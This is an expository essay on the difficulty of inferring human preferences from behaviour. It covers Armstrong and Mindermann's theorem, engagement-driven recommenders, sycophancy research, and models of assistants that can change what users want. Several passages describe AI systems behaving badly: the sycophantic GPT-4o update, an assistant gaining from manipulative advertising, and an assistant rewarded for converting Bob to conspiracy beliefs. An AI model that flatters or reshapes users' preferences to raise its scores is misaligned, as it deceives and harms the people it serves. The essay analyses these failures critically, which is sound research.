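A preference for simpler explanations is the obvious reason to reject the napkin theory, but it also favours three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both parts together.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ruth |
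|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Every choice she makes is right |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Every choice she makes is wrong |

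These pairs are short for the following reason:

1. Any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it.
2. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone.
3. Each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a few lines of code.
4. So each is close to the shortest pair that fits.

Preferring the simplest explanation has a second problem, which affects sensible pairs too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward function before acting on it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Somebody who wants salad and pursues it competently behaves exactly like somebody who hates salad and consistently pursues the opposite of what they want. The second description adds only two minus signs to the first, so simplicity barely distinguishes them.

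Small repairs don't solve the problem. A modeller could ban the three degenerate pairs, but mixtures of them would remain, such as a model in which Ruth cares about nothing on odd dates and is always right on even ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a *sensible* pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating wishes from mistakes. These points suggest that the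 sensible pair is complicated, but Ruth's behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that produces her behaviour might do so using her real wishes and biases, in which case the simplest explanation would be the right one.

The reversal argument survives this objection, though it depends on the programming language. Two minus signs make a program slightly longer, so a strict preference for the shortest program would reject the reversed pair if the sensible pair were the shortest. However, in a language whose basic operation is to *minimise*, some reversed pairs would be the shorter ones. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations have short programs, and concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.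 A language designed to favour the sensible pair would assume the answer in advance.

Physics seems to face the same difficulty. Someone could explain the history of the universe by an elaborate starting point and trivial laws, or by no starting point and one law that lists everything that happens. Physicists manage anyway, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this doesn't solve the problem for an assistant. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for making predictions, but an assistant can't treat two accounts of Ruth as interchangeable just because they predict the same lunches. It should order her salad according to one account and fries according to the other.

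### One event, three meanings

The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* applies the problem to an agent whose behaviour switches. The agent can press two buttons, and an outsider can trigger an event X. The agent presses the first button until X happens, then presses the second until X happens again, and so on. That is its entire program. The post gives three reward functions that fit:

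- R(0) rewards only the first button. X overrides what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery might.
- R(1) rewards only the second button. X releases the agent from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation.
- R(2) rewards whichever button the agent is currently pressing. X changes what it wants.

If X is hunger, and Ruth eats salad until she is hungry and fries afterwards, the three interpretations give an assistant different instructions.

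| What hunger does | Serve when she is full | Serve when she is hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides her wish for salad | Salad | Salad |
| Frees her from pressure to eat salad | Fries | Fries |
| Changes what she wants | Salad | Fries |

A switching model is the third interpretation, and under it Ruth never makes a mistake. If the modeller puts no limit on what can trigger a switch, the model therefore moves towards the degenerate pair in which everything she does is right. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler used the same freedom to fit any record of choices by adding orderings.

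Observing more behaviour may not separate the three explanations. If Ruth pays the canteen to take fries off Tuesday's menu, she may be protecting her real objective from hunger, the pressure to eat salad may have made her pay, or she may now have an objective that favours salad on Tuesday and will later have another. The earlier tests could tell some explanations apart because each restricted the planner in advance. For instance, Birnbaum's repeated questions separate errors from lasting changes only if errors are independent and preferences stay fixed within a session.

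Readers of the post objected that its button-pusher is too simple to have wishes, and one asked what a retractable pen wants. Another suggested that a reward function should be attributed to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the one that scores best. This is a good objection, because how a person thinks is evidence about her objective, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the modeller knows everything about what she does but nothing about how she thinks.

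Their own poker example shows how much the missing knowledge could matter. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. If she calls because her cards make her expect to win, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence makes her expect to lose, she wants him to win. She calls either way, but anyone who could read the steps of her reasoning would know what she wanted.

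Interpreting those steps also requires an assumption. In a computer program, we have to assume that the variable labelled "chance of winning" means what its name suggests, and nothing in a brain has a label. When Ke and colleagues compared the objectives they had inferred for mice with dopamine measurements, they had to assume that dopamine indicates what a mouse finds rewarding. That assumption is reasonable and has independent support, and brain data may well rule out many silly planners. But measurements alone can't settle whether hunger overrides Ruth's wishes or changes them.

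An assistant may also change a person's behaviour, a possibility that Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with manipulative advertising. Suppose Ruth scores 0.6 out of 1 on her objective without help, and would still score 0.6 after a campaign that made her crave something easy to supply. The assistant is 99% sure that her original objective would still be the right one to serve after the campaign, and gives a 1% chance to the craving, which it could satisfy completely. The expected score is then 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604 with the campaign, compared with 0.6 without it. An assistant can therefore have a reason to manipulate her even when it is nearly certain which objective is right.

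### Supplying the missing assumption

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, because observed behaviour cannot supply them. Even a very weak assumption can help identify what someone wants. In the comments on the post, a reader proposed assuming only that people learn. A toddler who at first eats either a cricket or a cupcake, but reliably picks the cupcake by the fiftieth try, probably prefers the cupcake. The same assumption leads to the wrong conclusion about a smoker who smokes more every month while wishing to quit.

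In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already tried specifying the biases in advance. They simulated people walking through a small town to find a meal. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program calculates how probable each of many possible people is, given the routes. These possible people differ in their tastes, beliefs and random errors, in how steeply they discount the future, and in whether they foresee their own temptation.

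In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two of three walks. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. From the same walks, Evans and colleagues' model, which includes temptation, gave a probability of 0.59, only slightly above even odds, that she preferred the café. This probability rose as the prior made large random errors less likely.

The conclusion depends on treating the pull of a nearby reward as a bias. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack example, a model like that of Evans and colleagues would take the person's preferences from the undiscounted totals, which favour the healthy snack. A modeller who took them from the values at the moment of eating would predict the same choices but conclude that the person prefers the unhealthy snack.

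Evans and colleagues checked their model against human judgement by showing routes like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people, who rated temptation as the best explanation. The participants had already seen the walker go to the café on two earlier occasions, which made temptation easier to infer. Their agreement with the model is good evidence that people share its normative assumption, at least in simple cases, but not independent evidence that the assumption is true.

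Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that models impatience as her only bias might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

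They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict, from a map and a reward function, the route of a simulated person with some bias, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. They then ran the network in reverse to find the reward function behind new routes. Assuming that the person plans in the same way on similar maps was not enough, because she would take the same routes if she had the opposite goal on every map and always chose the worst route for it. They also had to assume either that she plans close to optimally or that the researcher already knows her goal on some of the maps.

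The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so much less accurately than an exact calculation that this loss outweighed the gain. Better networks might fix that, but the need for known goals is harder to remove. A researcher could pay Ruth to reach a certain square and treat the payment as her goal, but this assumes that she cares about the money. It also assumes that she plans her lunch the way she plans a game, although Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

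Knowing a person's bias can even make it easier to infer her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that she is over-optimistic can infer which one she prefers.

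More recent work has mostly gone back to modelling particular limitations. *More Than Irrational* (2025) aims to infer how much a user can remember and what she currently believes. Like resource rationality, it assumes that she does the best she can within those limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also models attention. Beliefs add to the ambiguity. Ruth may order fries because she likes them, or because she wrongly believes the salad is yesterday's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour fails to determine an agent's model of the world, as well as its rewards.

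The same issue arises when developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that the method assumes these comparisons are rational and match people's long-term objectives. Developers can relax this assumption by multiplying the values in the Boltzmann rule by a number. A low number treats a comparison as close to a coin toss, so the comparison counts for little. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts this number for each response instead of each question, so that training can keep good judgements about questions that mislead most people, but someone still has to decide what counts as a misled judgement.

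*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) deliberately changes the rewards users meet, rather than just watching them, in order to diagnose their biases. Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary records equally well. But the theorem still applies, because Armstrong and Mindermann's π already includes what the person would do under every possible intervention. Interventions help only after the modeller has limited which planners to consider.

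### Asking people which choices were mistakes

Another approach is to let the person decide what counts as an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They showed participants six standard rules of rational choice as diagrams. One was independence of irrelevant alternatives, and another required choosing the same gamble every time the same pair was offered. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a relevant choice for them or to choose themselves. About 85% chose to follow each rule. Only about 10% chose to follow its opposite, which the researchers included to catch people who would agree to anything.

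Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed each participant any choices that broke a rule she had endorsed. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any decision from any stage might determine her payment.

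| Rule broken | Cases | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Same choice from the same pair | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

The high figure for independence of irrelevant alternatives is relevant to the attraction effect. In one of the researchers' examples, a participant prefers a 40% chance of $6 to a 20% chance of $10, but picks the $10 gamble when the menu also includes a decoy, a 20% chance of $7. A modeller could give her two preference orderings and have the decoy trigger the switch between them. Most people who saw such a conflict in their own choices preferred to remove it, which suggests that they wouldn't want an assistant to treat the two orderings as separate objectives. But a participant could remove the conflict by changing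 either choice, so the figure alone doesn't show which gamble an assistant should pick.

Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly make the normative assumption that a person who revises her decisions to make them consistent reveals that the original decisions were mistakes, because she had more information the second time. Without this assumption, the revision is only more behaviour, and a planner that ignores whatever reward function it is given could have produced both the original decisions and the revision.

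The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. In the laboratory, when people resolved a conflict by changing either the rule or their choices, but not both, they kept standard rules 79% of the time and the opposites of those rules 36% of the time. So most revisions probably involved more than obedience to whatever rule was on the screen. But in an online follow-up with 500 people and one difficult rule about mixing gambles, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. People who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to drop it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

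*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching", and raises the possibility that some people break the rules on purpose. The researcher also chooses the rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used an economic theory to decide which choices were inconsistent, then asked people to reconsider them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an older study in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational.

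The timing of the revision also matters for Ruth. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants made and revised their choices within about an hour, so they were probably in much the same state both times, whereas Ruth's conflict is between what she wants when hungry and when full. A modeller could show her both orders after breakfast and again just before lunch, and each time ask whether she wants a rule that gives her the same lunch whether she is hungry or full. If she chooses salad both times, that supports the view that hunger overrides her objective, provided the modeller accepts her considered answers as evidence of what she wants. If she changes each order to match whatever she wants at the moment, he will have observed the same switch again.

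## What a system serves when it learns from clicks and viewing time

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to reconsider their choices, but companies that recommend videos, posts or songs rarely do. Their software learns from what people click and how long they stay, which makes sense if each user has one utility function and follows it. Suppose Ruth opens a video app after dinner, meaning to watch for twenty minutes, and is still watching two hours later. Under that assumption, the extra viewing time is evidence that the app served her very well.

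### A well-meaning platform that sees only time spent

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away. Like the host, the platform in their model aims only to benefit its users, not to make a profit, but it judges their welfare by how much they watch.

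Like the two-self models in economics, theirs divides the user into two systems. The reflective system decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item before the reflective system can intervene. If not, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The model has four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
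- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The reflective system stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive system may then keep the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and gives up something else. So

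reflective value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the reflective value would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1 for Ruth.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 18 |
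| Much harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The platform measures only the number of items. Two of the changes lengthen her sessions from 5 items to 9, but one lowers the reflective value by 4 and the other raises it by 8. If the platform keeps increasing p, her sessions grow to 15 items, and the app is then worth nothing to her. If p increases any further, she quits. The number of items would rise steadily until then, so the platform would have no warning that it was about to lose one of its heaviest users.

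A little moreishness can still be good for her. Suppose the more gripping items are also better, so that v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1. Her reflective value then peaks at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55. Longer sessions can also mislead the platform when the impulsive system plays no part. Someone who wants to know how to pair her headphones might gain 9 from one clear video but only 5 from a series of five poor ones. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value.

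Kleinberg and colleagues openly make a normative assumption in their model. They acknowledge that we might say the user has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective ones as her actual preferences. They therefore assign no value to any enjoyment the impulsive system gets from the extra items.

The reflective system probably doesn't always decide whether to open the app, either. Someone who unlocks her phone dozens of times a day is unlikely to deliberate each time. If opening the app is impulsive too, she may keep coming back after it has stopped being worth her time, and the platform won't get even the late warning that her leaving would have given.

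### Data that could separate good content from compulsive content

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. If Ruth wanted to watch 5 items and watched 9, the 4 extra items imply that p is 0.8, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. The platform shouldn't simply minimise this extra viewing, because people who never open the app have none.

| What the platform checks | Sign of good content | Sign of compulsive content |
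|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after sessions of different lengths | Rises with length | Falls in the longest sessions |
| Number of people who open the app | Holds up as sessions get longer | Falls as sessions get longer |
| What people do at a suggested break | Carry on watching | Leave |
| Effect of playing the next video automatically | Small | Large |
| Demand for optional break reminders | Stays low | Rises as the platform increases viewing time |

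Surveys produce far less data than viewing does, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't propose replacing viewing data with surveys. A platform could use surveys to learn where viewing time is a good guide, and rely on it there.

The platform still has to assume what each test does. A break is informative only if it interrupts the impulsive system without affecting the reflective one, but Ruth might leave at a break because it reminded her of the washing-up. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that data alone cannot support these conclusions.

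Even offering more choice can have mixed effects. If each suggested video has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive system's attention, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five suggestions will. Adding suggestions gives the reflective system better options but makes it less likely to be the system that chooses.

### Teaching the algorithm by refusing its suggestions

Ruth could try to correct the algorithm herself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what this would take. In its model, her reflective system decides whether to accept each recommendation, and her impulsive system decides how long she stays with it. The algorithm is designed to maximise the time she spends, and it updates its estimate of what kind of user she is whenever she accepts or refuses a recommendation.

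In an example adapted from Shirali, Ruth wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer for 30 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. If she accepts whatever she is offered, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will not play calm music. To change this, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time, so that each offer of the singer leads to less than 10 minutes of listening on average.

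Refusing costs her something, because she would still rather hear the singer than nothing. Suppose each recommendation of the singer is worth 8 to her and each one of calm music is worth 10. Suppose also that the algorithm offers the singer by default because most other users want her. A refusal then costs Ruth 8 now and gains her 2 on every later recommendation. It pays off only if she looks ahead by more than

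10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. If Ruth looks less far ahead than this, she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that she would prefer something else. If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look ahead by more than 10 recommendations. The burden is therefore greatest when the two options are nearly equally good, which is also when she loses least from each wrong recommendation.

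Shirali proposes adding a button that takes a little effort to press and only signals disinterest. Ruth could press it and still listen to the singer some of the time. If the effort counts as a loss of 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to about 3.9. But by the same formula, the button helps less as the temptation grows. If the singer held her attention for 100 minutes instead of 30, the horizon would fall only to about 4.9.

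These figures are probably optimistic, because the model assumes that users know what everything is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. The model also holds Ruth's wishes fixed within a session but lets them change between sessions, so an algorithm that remembers the morning's refusals will play the wrong music if she wants the singer in the evening. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, find a similar trade-off. People who click less to stop recommendations from shifting their opinions miss content they would have enjoyed.

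### How much use is unwanted

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults to find out how much of their phone use people would rather avoid. They tracked time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately, so it worked as a commitment.

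Participants who could limit their use of these apps were not paid to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 minutes a day less on the apps than the group without access to limits, a reduction of 16%.

The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. The offer cut their use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted, by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after it ended, and by 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. Using the apps therefore seems to be partly a habit, in which more use today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. Including this effect, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. By self-control problems they mean that people use the apps more than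 they would have chosen in advance.

The 22-minute reduction is more reliable than the 31% estimate, which depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, among volunteers, and the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal screen time. Another reason for caution is that many of the gym members Carrera and colleagues studied took contracts that made little sense. But participants in the screen-time experiment kept their limits for weeks, and those who used them more also tended to report a stronger wish to cut down. On the higher estimate, a platform that treated every minute of use as a sign of approval would be wrong about nearly a third of those minutes.

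*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines which posts an engagement-based system selects. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

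Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the recent set. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially in politics.

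The audit's results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' view that engagement can be a reasonable guide to some content and a bad guide to other content on the same platform. They don't show that the algorithm served people badly in every respect. The audit covered only about twenty tweets per person at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

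### Immediate approval as a training signal

Developers of chat assistants can collect a more explicit signal, a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Unlike viewing time, this is a judgement, but the user usually makes it before she knows how the advice turned out.

In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards it used to train an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

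The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed. But it does illustrate the danger of using immediate approval both to train a model and to test it. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during testing too.

People's approval of a chatbot can change with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it sound warmer and more eager for a relationship in some groups, and colder and more formal in others. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4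 points. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

Yet users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no detectable psychological or social benefit. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which developers typically use in training, overstate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. The experiment shows which behaviour such ratings would favour, but because no model was trained on them, it does not show how a trained model would behave. Users still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, so the early ratings overstated their preference but were right about its direction.

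*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this. The paper suggests that this may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, or that people may really want to defer to the assistant.

Sycophancy is common among chat assistants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophantic answers increased users' trust in the model. But it is less clear that human approval is the main cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three datasets in which people judged which of several answers was better.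 It measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable to the user than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Users of an open comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

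Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that people teach assistants to flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of sycophancy. Putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Even so, the largest figure in the table comes from people choosing answers for themselves, the setting of the three most like a thumbs-up button. Training can also magnify a weak preference. If people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, a system that always gives the answer with the higher predicted score will flatter them every time, other things being equal. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result that optimising a learned reward can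 amplify biases in the data in this way.

### Whether asking people is any better

If clicks are unreliable, a platform could ask people what they want, but their answers may be no better. People may describe the tastes they would like to have, or get tired of the questions. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, participants who received neither limits nor payments underestimated their future use by about 4%, even when reminded of their recent use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results also suggest that stated preferences depend on who answers and what they are asked to judge. A thumbs-up is a stated preference too, so the trouble with ChatGPT's update came partly from believing what people said.

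These are good reasons not to replace one target with another. But surveys can still be useful if their errors differ from those in clicks. The next video tempts Ruth less when she answers a question about last week's viewing than when she is watching. If she also sets a limit, gives up money for it and keeps it for three months, she probably isn't doing so to sound virtuous. Allcott and colleagues found that people would give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to limits, and that those who valued limits more also tended to report more signs of addiction. Developers of chat assistants could ask for a second rating weeks later, when users know whether the advice helped.

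All these checks favour what Ruth prefers when she isn't watching. A platform that relies on them assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that her reflective preferences are her real ones. Those preferences may not be kinder or wiser than the ones behind her clicks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

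## Choosing which of a person's objectives to serve

An assistant may know what a person wants when she is planning and what she wants when she is tempted, and still have to decide which to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case much like Ruth's. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food.

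Whatever the assistant does, it will disobey one of Alice's instructions. Unlike a note on the fridge, it can also change what she wants. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and feel fine about it, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

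### A model in which the objective can change

Researchers usually model an assistant's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This changes the model in two ways:

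- The assistant's action a can change θ as well as the situation s, so the rule for what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, which scores every event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state.

In the earlier formula U(x, s), fries eaten while hungry had only one value for Ruth. Here they have two, because full Ruth and hungry Ruth each have a view on what hungry Ruth should eat.

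A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If some policy is best according to all of them, the assistant can follow it without choosing between them. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was that behaviour doesn't reveal the objective, whereas this ambiguity remains even if the assistant knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them, as Carroll and colleagues assume.

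The main example is Bob, whose assistant can either do nothing or push conspiracy content at him. Pushing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. Bob scores the assistant's actions differently depending on whether he is currently a conspiracy theorist.

| | Do nothing | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob doesn't want the content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob wants it even if he stops being one. The total scores over ten steps are as follows.

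| Who scores the ten steps | Do nothing throughout | Push throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Converted Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

### Following the objective of the moment

The simplest rule is to do what the person wants now, so Alice gets her fast food. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants already target the user's currently inferred preferences. The rule respects Alice's freedom to change her mind, and nobody has to decide which Alice is the real one. The assistant leaves Bob alone as long as he is his original self, but if somebody else has converted him, it keeps giving him conspiracy theories.

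The assistant may also have partly shaped what a person wants now. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that language models rarely ask what a vague question means. They tend to fill in the gaps and answer confidently, and an answer that fits the user's leanings can reinforce those leanings.

Carroll and colleagues study a strict version of the rule, *myopic reward*, in which the assistant maximises only the reward from its next action. Such an assistant gains nothing from making Alice easier to please later, but influencing her can still earn reward immediately. For example, an assistant that counts only the next click will choose a clickbait headline, which a reader may enjoy at first before losing faith in the service. YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid this problem.

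It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. A video service may choose one video at a time, each time picking the one it expects to lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the service keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like a system that plans the whole session.

Another rule, *real-time reward*, covers the whole period but scores each moment by the objective active at that moment. This seems fair because each moment is judged by the objective of the person living through it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise total clicks come close to this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

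In Bob's case, converting him scores higher under this rule than leaving him alone. Original Bob judges the first push and gives it −100. Converted Bob judges the next nine and gives each of them 100, so the total is 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Over two steps, pushing would score 0 and doing nothing 20, so conversion scores higher only if there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for changes that can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change, by her new objective, is higher than the best she could average by her old one, then making the change scores higher over a long enough period, however low the scores are at first.

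Ruth's assistant could exploit her switching in the same way. Suppose a salad scores 6 when she orders it at half past nine, and fries score 10 when she orders them at noon. An assistant that maximises these scores will learn to ask her at noon.

The rule can favour influencing a person even when both her objectives rank doing nothing higher. In another of the paper's examples, the person starts with an objective that gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence. Influence gives her a second objective, which scores doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. Because the second objective gives both actions higher scores, influence earns more in total. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing her nine times and doing nothing at the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

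Saying that 185 is better than 50 requires a common scale for the two objectives. It is doubtful that one exists, since the numbers come from what the person reports in each state. If there were one, a defender could argue that the assistant should make the change, just as a doctor might treat a depression that makes everything seem worthless. Without one, original Bob could block his conversion by scoring the first push at −10,000, and converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the scores would never settle.

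### Fixing one objective for the whole period

The assistant could instead score everything by the person's *initial* objective. It would then seem to have nothing to gain by changing her objective, because the new one wouldn't affect the score. It would refuse Alice fast food and never push original Bob.

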